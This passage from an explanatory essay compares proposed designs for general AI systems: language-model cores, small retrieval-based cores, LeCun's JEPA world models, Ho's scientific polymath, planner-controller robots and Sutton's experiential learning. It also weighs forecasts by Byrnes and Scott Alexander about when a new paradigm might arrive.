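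This argument is strong for well-documented subjects, but much of what people learn at work isn't in any public text. *CL-BENCH* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of tasks that depend on knowledge a model has to get from the context. A large private codebase is a good example of such knowledge. It is more like a small field than a list of facts, because its parts make sense only in relation to one another, and nobody will publish a textbook on it before the next model is trained.

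The argument is also weaker over longer periods. Byrnes imagines a group of brilliant people sealed in a virtual world for a century, who come out with new sciences and schools of philosophy, each built on ideas that didn't exist when they went in. He doubts that models with fixed weights and very long context windows could do the same. In practice, nobody seals models off like this. Developers can train each new model on what the last one discovered, including hundreds of proofs from 2026, so a series of models may be able to acquire fields that no single one of them could. Each step currently takes months, and people still decide what goes into the training text.

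## Where a language model might sit in a future general system

Training each new model on the previous model's discoveries is one way to work around the limits of fixed weights. Researchers have proposed more ambitious approaches, and they disagree about whether a language model should do all, some or none of the work in a future general system. Several designs rely on a world model, an internal representation that predicts how a situation will change, including in response to actions. The table outlines five possibilities.

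| Design | Path of information | Role of the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Language model as the core | Request → model → tools, notes and other agents → model → result | Plans, reasons and decides |
| Small reasoning core | Question → small model → search → documents → small model → answer | Reasons, but looks most facts up |
| Language model as a module | Senses → world model → comparison of possible actions → movement | Translates between words and the other parts |
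| Planner and controller | Request and images → model → short instruction → controller → joints | Plans the steps |
| Replacement | Senses → learning agent → action → consequences → changed weights | None |

### The language model at the centre

Most AI companies are building systems with a language model at the core. The model reads its context window and writes either an answer or a command, such as a search or a program to run. Ordinary software carries out the command and adds the result to the context window, and the model continues. Notes in files carry information from one session to the next. In a team of agents, a lead model writes instructions for the others, which work in their own context windows and send back reports.

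This design has by far the best record of the five. The August work on the Riemann zeros and the search for new enzymes both relied on it. *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) reports another case, in which a research system built on an unreleased Anthropic model proved a quantum conjecture from 2008 by its third day.

A team of agents can take in far more text than a single model. Suppose 60 agents each read 500,000 tokens and send a 2,000-token report to a lead model. Together, the reports summarise 30 million tokens in 120,000, which would easily fit into DeepSeek-V4's context window. But each agent has to decide what to leave out without knowing what the others have found. If a discovery depends on combining two details from different sets of papers, as Swanson's fish oil idea did, the two agents that read them may each leave out their half.

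The design would probably fail if models stopped improving at some important kind of task, however many tools, notes and attempts they had. Byrnes expects this to happen when models try to learn a truly new field. A company could look for signs of it by letting a model keep notes on private code for six months and comparing its progress with that of an employee who started on the same day. If the notes stopped helping after a few weeks while the employee kept improving, that would suggest a limit.

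### A small core that looks things up

Removing much of a model's knowledge, as Karpathy would like, would also make it far smaller. In 2025 he suggested that about a billion weights might eventually be enough. At two bytes each, they would take up 2 gigabytes, so the model could run on a phone. When it needed the date of a battle or the width of a hose, it would detect that the fact was missing, search for it and put the result into its context window.

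Nobody has built quite what Karpathy describes, but small models already show that reasoning ability can be partly separated from factual knowledge. Microsoft's Phi-4, released in December 2024, has 14 billion weights. It scored 80% on a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 75% for GPT-4o. On a test of obscure facts, it scored 3% and GPT-4o scored 39%, partly because Microsoft had trained Phi-4 to decline questions it was likely to get wrong. Larger models also wrote much of Phi-4's training text, so training a small core may require large models.

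Searching works best when you know what you are missing. A technician who has worked out that a pump is broken can look up its part number. But someone looking for a treatment for Raynaud's syndrome would have no reason to search for fish oil unless they already knew how it affects blood. A small model with a good library to search might therefore do well on an exam and still be worse than a large model at connecting ideas from different fields.

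Concepts are also harder to look up than facts. If Byrnes is right, developers would have to keep the concepts of every field they wanted the core to work in, which might take up much of the space they saved by removing facts. The design would fail if removing them always damaged the reasoning.

### Language and thought as separate systems

In 2024 Kyle Mahowald, Anna Ivanova and colleagues distinguished two kinds of skill with language. Formal competence is knowing its rules and patterns, such as which verb form goes with which subject. Functional competence is the ability to do things with language, which also takes reasoning, knowledge of the world, and an idea of what other people are thinking. They argued that language models had become very good at formal competence but were still patchy at functional competence. Because people rely on different brain networks for the two, Mahowald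 and colleagues expected models to need a similar division, which developers might build in or which might emerge during training.

Han and colleagues' experiments suggest that some of this division emerges without anyone designing it. That is a reason not to build separate modules by hand, unless a module needs data that text doesn't contain.

Yann LeCun thinks the most important module does need such data. In a design he proposed in 2022, a perception module turns sensory input into a representation of the current situation. An actor proposes sequences of actions, and a world model predicts where each would lead. A cost module rates how bad each predicted outcome is, by built-in standards, such as avoiding damage, and by learned ones. The actor looks for the sequence with the lowest cost. The design also includes a short-term memory and a configurator that adjusts the other modules to the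 task. A language model could translate a request into a goal and describe the result, but the planning would happen without words.

Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that LeCun calls language models a dead end and has left Meta to build world models at a new company, AMI Labs.

### Predicting a representation

A program that predicts the next image from a camera inside a dishwasher has to predict every glint on the water, although hardly any matter to the repair. LeCun argued in a September talk that predicting pixels is the wrong problem, according to 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*. His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder turns each image into a short list of numbers, called a representation. A predictor then uses the current representation and a planned action to predict the next representation. The encoder can leave out the glints because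 the system never has to generate the next image.

Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, describe a particularly simple version, whose loss has two terms:

loss = (predicted representation − actual representation)² + 0.1 × collapse penalty

The squared difference is a sum over all the numbers in the list. Minimizing it alone allows a useless solution called collapse, in which the encoder turns every image into the same list and the predictor is always right but has learned nothing. The penalty prevents this by measuring how far the representations depart from a bell-shaped spread in 1,024 random directions. Identical representations would form a spike instead of a bell, so the penalty would be large.

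To plan, the system compares predicted outcomes with a goal. Suppose each representation has only two numbers, and the goal image, which shows a block in its target position, becomes (3, 1). The model predicts that pushing the block from the left will end at (2, 1) and that pushing from behind will end at (0, 1). Their squared distances from the goal are 1 and 9, so the system pushes from the left. After a few movements, it takes a new image and plans again, because prediction errors grow the further ahead it plans.

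LeWorldModel has 15 million weights and takes a few hours to train on one processor. *LeWAM* (Fu, Siebert and colleagues, 2026) added a part that learns to propose promising actions, so that planning need not begin with random ones. Across ten simulated tasks, LeWAM succeeded 93.5% of the time and LeWorldModel 50.9%. Most of the goals were 25 steps away. When Fu and colleagues moved the goals in four tasks to 100 steps away, which is still far fewer steps than a dishwasher repair would take, LeWAM succeeded 46.2% of the time and LeWorldModel 10.9%.

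These systems also need someone to supply the goal, usually as an image. *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (2026) lists this and slow planning among the unsolved problems. An image is a particularly poor way to specify a repair, since a working pump may look exactly like a broken one.

Language can supply the goal instead. 智东西's *智澄AI联合清华、斯坦福发布世界模型，参数仅3910万* (2026) describes JEPA Dots, a robot model in which a small language encoder represents the instruction. The part that predicts consequences does not receive this information, because picking up the red cup should have the same result whether the robot's owner asked for the red cup or the blue one. With 39 million weights, JEPA Dots succeeded 84.9% of the time on 40 tasks it had trained on. A 240-million-weight version of SmolVLA, which builds on a language model, had scored 82.8%. JEPA Dots is a good small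 example of language as a module, but success on familiar tasks is weak evidence that it could handle an unfamiliar kitchen.

### What LeCun's company has shown so far

AMI Labs has raised $1.03 billion, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). Its website says that "real intelligence does not start in language" and lists intended uses in industry, robotics and healthcare. The company has said little about products. Michael Rabbat, one of its founders, told a conference in September that it was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026). Begeek's *World models* (2026) suggests the silence is strategic because naming a market would attract competitors.

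The company World Labs has been more open. Its *Research & Insights* announced the release of a new world model, Atlas, in November, with tools for developers. Atlas generates worlds that people can explore on a screen, so it has to produce the visible detail that a JEPA leaves out.

Much of the published evidence for JEPA comes from outside AMI. LeCun co-wrote the LeWorldModel paper under his New York University affiliation, and the LeWAM paper lists no AMI affiliations. In October, French Tech Journal (2026) highlighted H-JEPA because all five of its authors list AMI as an affiliation. H-JEPA is meant to predict on several timescales at once, which long tasks seem to require.

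AMI also appears on an October paper about whether models trained separately on images and on text arrive at the same representation of the world. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) prove that under idealised conditions JEPAs will arrive at the same representation, apart from a rotation, if they learn from pairs of observations of the same scene. Two people's captions for one photograph make a good pair, but the beginning and end of a document make a bad one because they share the writer's habits as well as the subject. Balestriero and LeCun treat next-token prediction as a JEPA that learns from bad pairs.

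Balestriero and LeCun then trained a text JEPA with 109 million weights and compared it with a vision model. For each item, they found its ten nearest neighbours according to each model and counted how many appeared on both lists. The average was 1.84, compared with 1.54 when a language model with 72 billion weights took the JEPA's place. The JEPA needed far fewer weights, but both overlaps are small, and matching neighbours is a very different task from planning a repair. The proof also doesn't cover JEPAs that predict the effects of actions, which are the kind LeCun's design needs.

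The result is in tension with the claim that language models are a dead end. If next-token prediction is an inefficient JEPA, companies with enough text and computing power may be able to tolerate the inefficiency. LeCun's design would lose much of its appeal if general-purpose language models kept improving at robot tasks as fast as they have recently, or if H-JEPA and its successors still failed when the goal was far away.

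### A scientific polymath trained on measurements

Shirley Ho, an astrophysicist who founded the research collaboration Polymathic AI, also thinks text is not enough, but she would add scientific measurements rather than a body. *Building an AI Polymath* (Ho, 2026) proposes a single model that learns from telescopes, pressure sensors, medical scanners, simulations and scientific literature. The model would convert all of these, together with information about how each instrument works, into shared representations. A language model could use such a system as a tool, or the two could eventually merge.

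An early model in astronomy has learned from more than 200 million objects, observed in 39 ways. It can sharpen low-resolution images and spectra, but all its data come from astronomy. To test whether knowledge carries over between fields, Ho suggests training one model on field A and then on field B, and another on field B alone with the same amount of computing power. If the first model does better at B, something it learned from A was useful.

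Small and medium-sized tests of this kind have found such a benefit in fluid dynamics, where training on biological fluids or ocean simulations helped models with aerodynamics and astrophysics. This is good evidence that the fields are connected, because the comparison controls for computing power. But the fields are close, since similar equations describe many kinds of fluid. It would be more impressive if data on fluids improved a model of genes. The proposal would look much weaker if the benefit disappeared whenever the fields were far apart. Ho also admits that nobody has a rigorous measure of "polymathic intelligence".

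Ho's polymath would also cover only the natural sciences. It might find a pattern that links two of them, but the proposal doesn't cover the arts or skilled trades.

### A planner joined to a fast controller

Robots often have to react faster than a large language model can. If a wet glass slips from a robot's hand, then after t seconds it has fallen

distance in metres = ½ × 9.8 × t²

A slipping object falls about a tenth of a millimetre in 5 milliseconds, and a tighter grip may still save it. In an eighth of a second it falls nearly 8 centimetres.

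The robot company Figure divided the work this way in Helix, a system it announced in February 2025. A model with 7 billion weights, trained on text and images, interprets the scene and the instruction 7 to 9 times a second. It passes a list of numbers to a controller with 80 million weights, which adjusts the joints 200 times a second. The large model provides general knowledge, such as what a pump is, and the small one provides the skill of holding things.

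Anthropic found that models do better when they supervise a trained controller, which is a good reason to divide the work this way for now. The division would be unnecessary if models became fast and skilled enough to control the joints themselves. It could also be harmful if important information didn't reach the model. A technician can feel a plastic clip starting to give, but a model that receives only images may not detect the problem until the clip has snapped.

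The large model need not be a language model, either. *OpenWAM* starts with a model that predicts video and trains it further on 14,640 hours of recordings of robots and people at work. Another network then computes which actions would lead from one predicted frame to the next. If robots built this way consistently did better than those built on language models, it would suggest that learning how things move helps a robot more than learning from text about them.

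### One repair in two designs

Suppose a robot has to remove a piece of glass from a dishwasher's pump. The table compares two ways it might do this, one using a language model as planner and the other using LeCun's design.

| Stage | Language model and controller | LeCun's design |
|---|---|---|
| Set the goal | The model turns the owner's complaint into a list of steps | A language module or a person supplies a goal, such as blades that turn freely |
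| Cut the power | The step is in the plan because repair guides include it | The cost module must penalise the risk of a shock |
| Take off the cover | The model sends an instruction to pull the left clip, and the controller moves the hand | The actor proposes movements, and the world model predicts what each will do to the clip |
| Deal with a stuck clip | The model sees that the cover hasn't moved and suggests another method | The system compares the clip's position with its prediction and makes a new plan |
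| Check the repair | The model asks the owner to run a short cycle and look for water | The system compares the new situation with the goal |

The two designs would probably fail at different points. Cutting the power changes almost nothing that a camera can see, so a world model trained on video would probably learn little about it. A language model can learn from text that this step comes first. It may also have learned from a forum post that the clip on this machine has to be pushed down before it comes out.

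The stuck clip suits LeCun's design better. Someone may have written that the plastic is brittle, but not how far this particular clip will bend. A good world model could compare the likely effects of a gentle pull and a hard one before the robot tried either. No existing system can do this reliably with an unfamiliar dishwasher. A robot that could do the whole repair would probably need both kinds of knowledge.

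### Starting again

Richard Sutton would replace the language model with an agent that learns from experience throughout its life. In a design called OaK, which he presented in 2025, the agent estimates how much reward to expect from each situation and corrects the estimate as it goes. In its simplest form, the correction is:

new value = old value + rate × (reward + value of next situation − old value)

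Suppose the agent gives an open pump a value of 5. It then sees the piece of glass, which has a value of 8, but gets no reward yet. With a learning rate of 0.1, the value of the open pump rises to 5.3. Over many repairs, credit for the final success spreads back to the earlier steps. The agent also sets itself smaller problems, such as loosening a screw, and learns a skill for each one. It learns to predict the result of using each skill and can then plan with them.

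AlphaZero is the best support for Sutton's idea, but it could play millions of games against itself, and nobody will let a robot make millions of damaging mistakes in real kitchens. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, has raised $1.1 billion for a company that aims to build a "superlearner" without human data, according to PulseAugur's *advanced machine intelligence*. The case for starting from scratch would be much weaker if reinforcement learning on top of a language model gave the same benefits, since the model would already have learned from most of what people have written.

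In 2025, Byrnes made the bolder forecast that language models would never become superintelligent but that a learning algorithm like the brain's would, probably in 5 to 25 years. He regards the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, as more or less one learning algorithm repeated across about 100 million similar units. As evidence that the design is simple, he cites the small size of the genome, as Patel did, and the fact that the same design has allowed people to invent farming, computers and rockets.

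Byrnes also guesses that this algorithm could reach human level with a thousandth of the computing power that companies used to train language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the new system would take about 2 × 10²². Ten high-end processors, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, could do that in 23 days. He thinks that such an algorithm might go from seeming irrelevant to being superintelligent in two years or less, with little warning.

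The brain proves that a physical system can learn in this way, but not that the algorithm is simple or that anyone is close to finding it. Some critics think the cortex does roughly what a language model does. They believe a language model mainly lacks the brain's other machinery, including the parts involved in motivation, and that engineers might be able to add an equivalent. Others point out that several alternatives to the transformer, the standard design for language models, have matched it without clearly beating it. This could mean that scale matters more than the algorithm, although the alternatives may all share the same weakness.

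Claude's 3-SAT algorithm and Opus 5.5's results on TasteVal already go well beyond what Byrnes forecast for language models, which he expected to remain research aids, in the same category as a search engine or a software library. He could still be right that fixed weights prevent a model from building a new science, but it now seems more likely that language models would play a large part in finding their own replacement. A model would refute him if it founded a company and built it up to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help, which is his own example of something language models will never do.

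### Does the borrowing from brains do any work?

All five designs use neural networks, and people often describe the designs' parts in terms from psychology or neuroscience. We can judge how much a comparison with the brain adds to the argument for a design by checking whether the argument still holds without the comparison.

The argument for a fast controller would survive without the brain analogy. Figure's publicity compares Helix to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast and slow thinking, but the need to react quickly to a falling glass is reason enough to build it that way. LeCun's argument for JEPA would also survive, because predicting every glint of light is wasteful regardless of how brains work. Engineers can test these ideas on robots, even though brains may have suggested them.

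Karpathy's idea of a small core depends a little more on the analogy with the human brain. He thinks people's poor memory for detail forces them to look for general patterns. If so, removing knowledge from a model might improve its reasoning as well as make it smaller. Developers could check this by training models that differ only in how many facts they have seen. The analogy is useful here because it suggests an experiment whose result doesn't depend on the analogy itself.

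Mahowald and colleagues base their division on evidence from patients and brain scans. It shows that language and reasoning are separable in people, but not that engineers have to separate them in advance.

Sutton's work has also influenced neuroscience. He developed his learning rule partly from research on animals, and it worked on computers before Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague reported in 1997 that dopamine neurons in monkeys signal something very similar to the correction in the rule. This is some evidence that animals learn in the way he describes, but it doesn't show that a machine must learn everything that way.

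Byrnes's forecast depends almost entirely on the brain analogy. Without the brain as an example, there would be little reason to expect that a far more efficient algorithm exists, and his estimates of its computing needs come largely from his views about what brains compute. His forecast may still be right, but it is only as reliable as his account of the cortex, which many neuroscientists would dispute.

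### Would a new paradigm take long to arrive?

People sometimes conclude that if language models are not enough, general AI must be far away. Scott Alexander argues against this in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. The transformer was nine years old when he wrote, and he dates modern deep learning to 2010, sixteen years earlier. He then applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a certain time will typically last about as long again. One version of the rule gives:

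chance of a comparable advance within t years = t / (t + years since the last one)

This gives a 50% chance of an advance as important as the transformer within nine years, and a 25% chance within three. It gives a 25% chance of one as important as deep learning within a little over five years. Many people who think language models will be enough for general AI expect it at about the same time.

Alexander also expects companies to use a new idea quickly. The transformer took five years to lead to ChatGPT, mostly because companies had to scale it up, and they now have the computers to scale up a new one. That seems right if the new method runs well on the same processors, but a method that constantly changed the model's weights might need different hardware.

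The estimate depends heavily on how fundamental the missing idea is. If it were as fundamental as neural networks, which date from the 1950s, the formula would give only about a 7% chance within five years. Alexander thinks the missing idea is unlikely to be that fundamental, because the brain is also a neural network. But even an advance as important as the transformer might not supply what was missing. If only half of such advances did, the 25% chance would fall to about 12%. His argument is a good reason not to be confident that general AI is decades away, but it is less useful as a forecast.

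In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, one reader who had relied on Byrnes's argument about continual learning admitted they now had "no escape". Another thought companies could already build continual learning into their models but had little reason to while they were releasing new ones every few months. A third pointed out that the speed of learning also matters. If a person needs 5 to 10 demonstrations of a task, a system that learns a hundred times more slowly needs 500 to 1,000, and few employers would have the patience to provide them.

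Alexander expects any new paradigm to take over where language models stop and progress to continue at about the same rate, because companies will look for a new paradigm only when scaling stops working. Byrnes expects a small group to find it while the companies are still working on language models. If an algorithm needed only a thousandth of the computing power, there would be no reason to expect its progress to follow the old trend, and people tracking that trend might be the last to notice the change.
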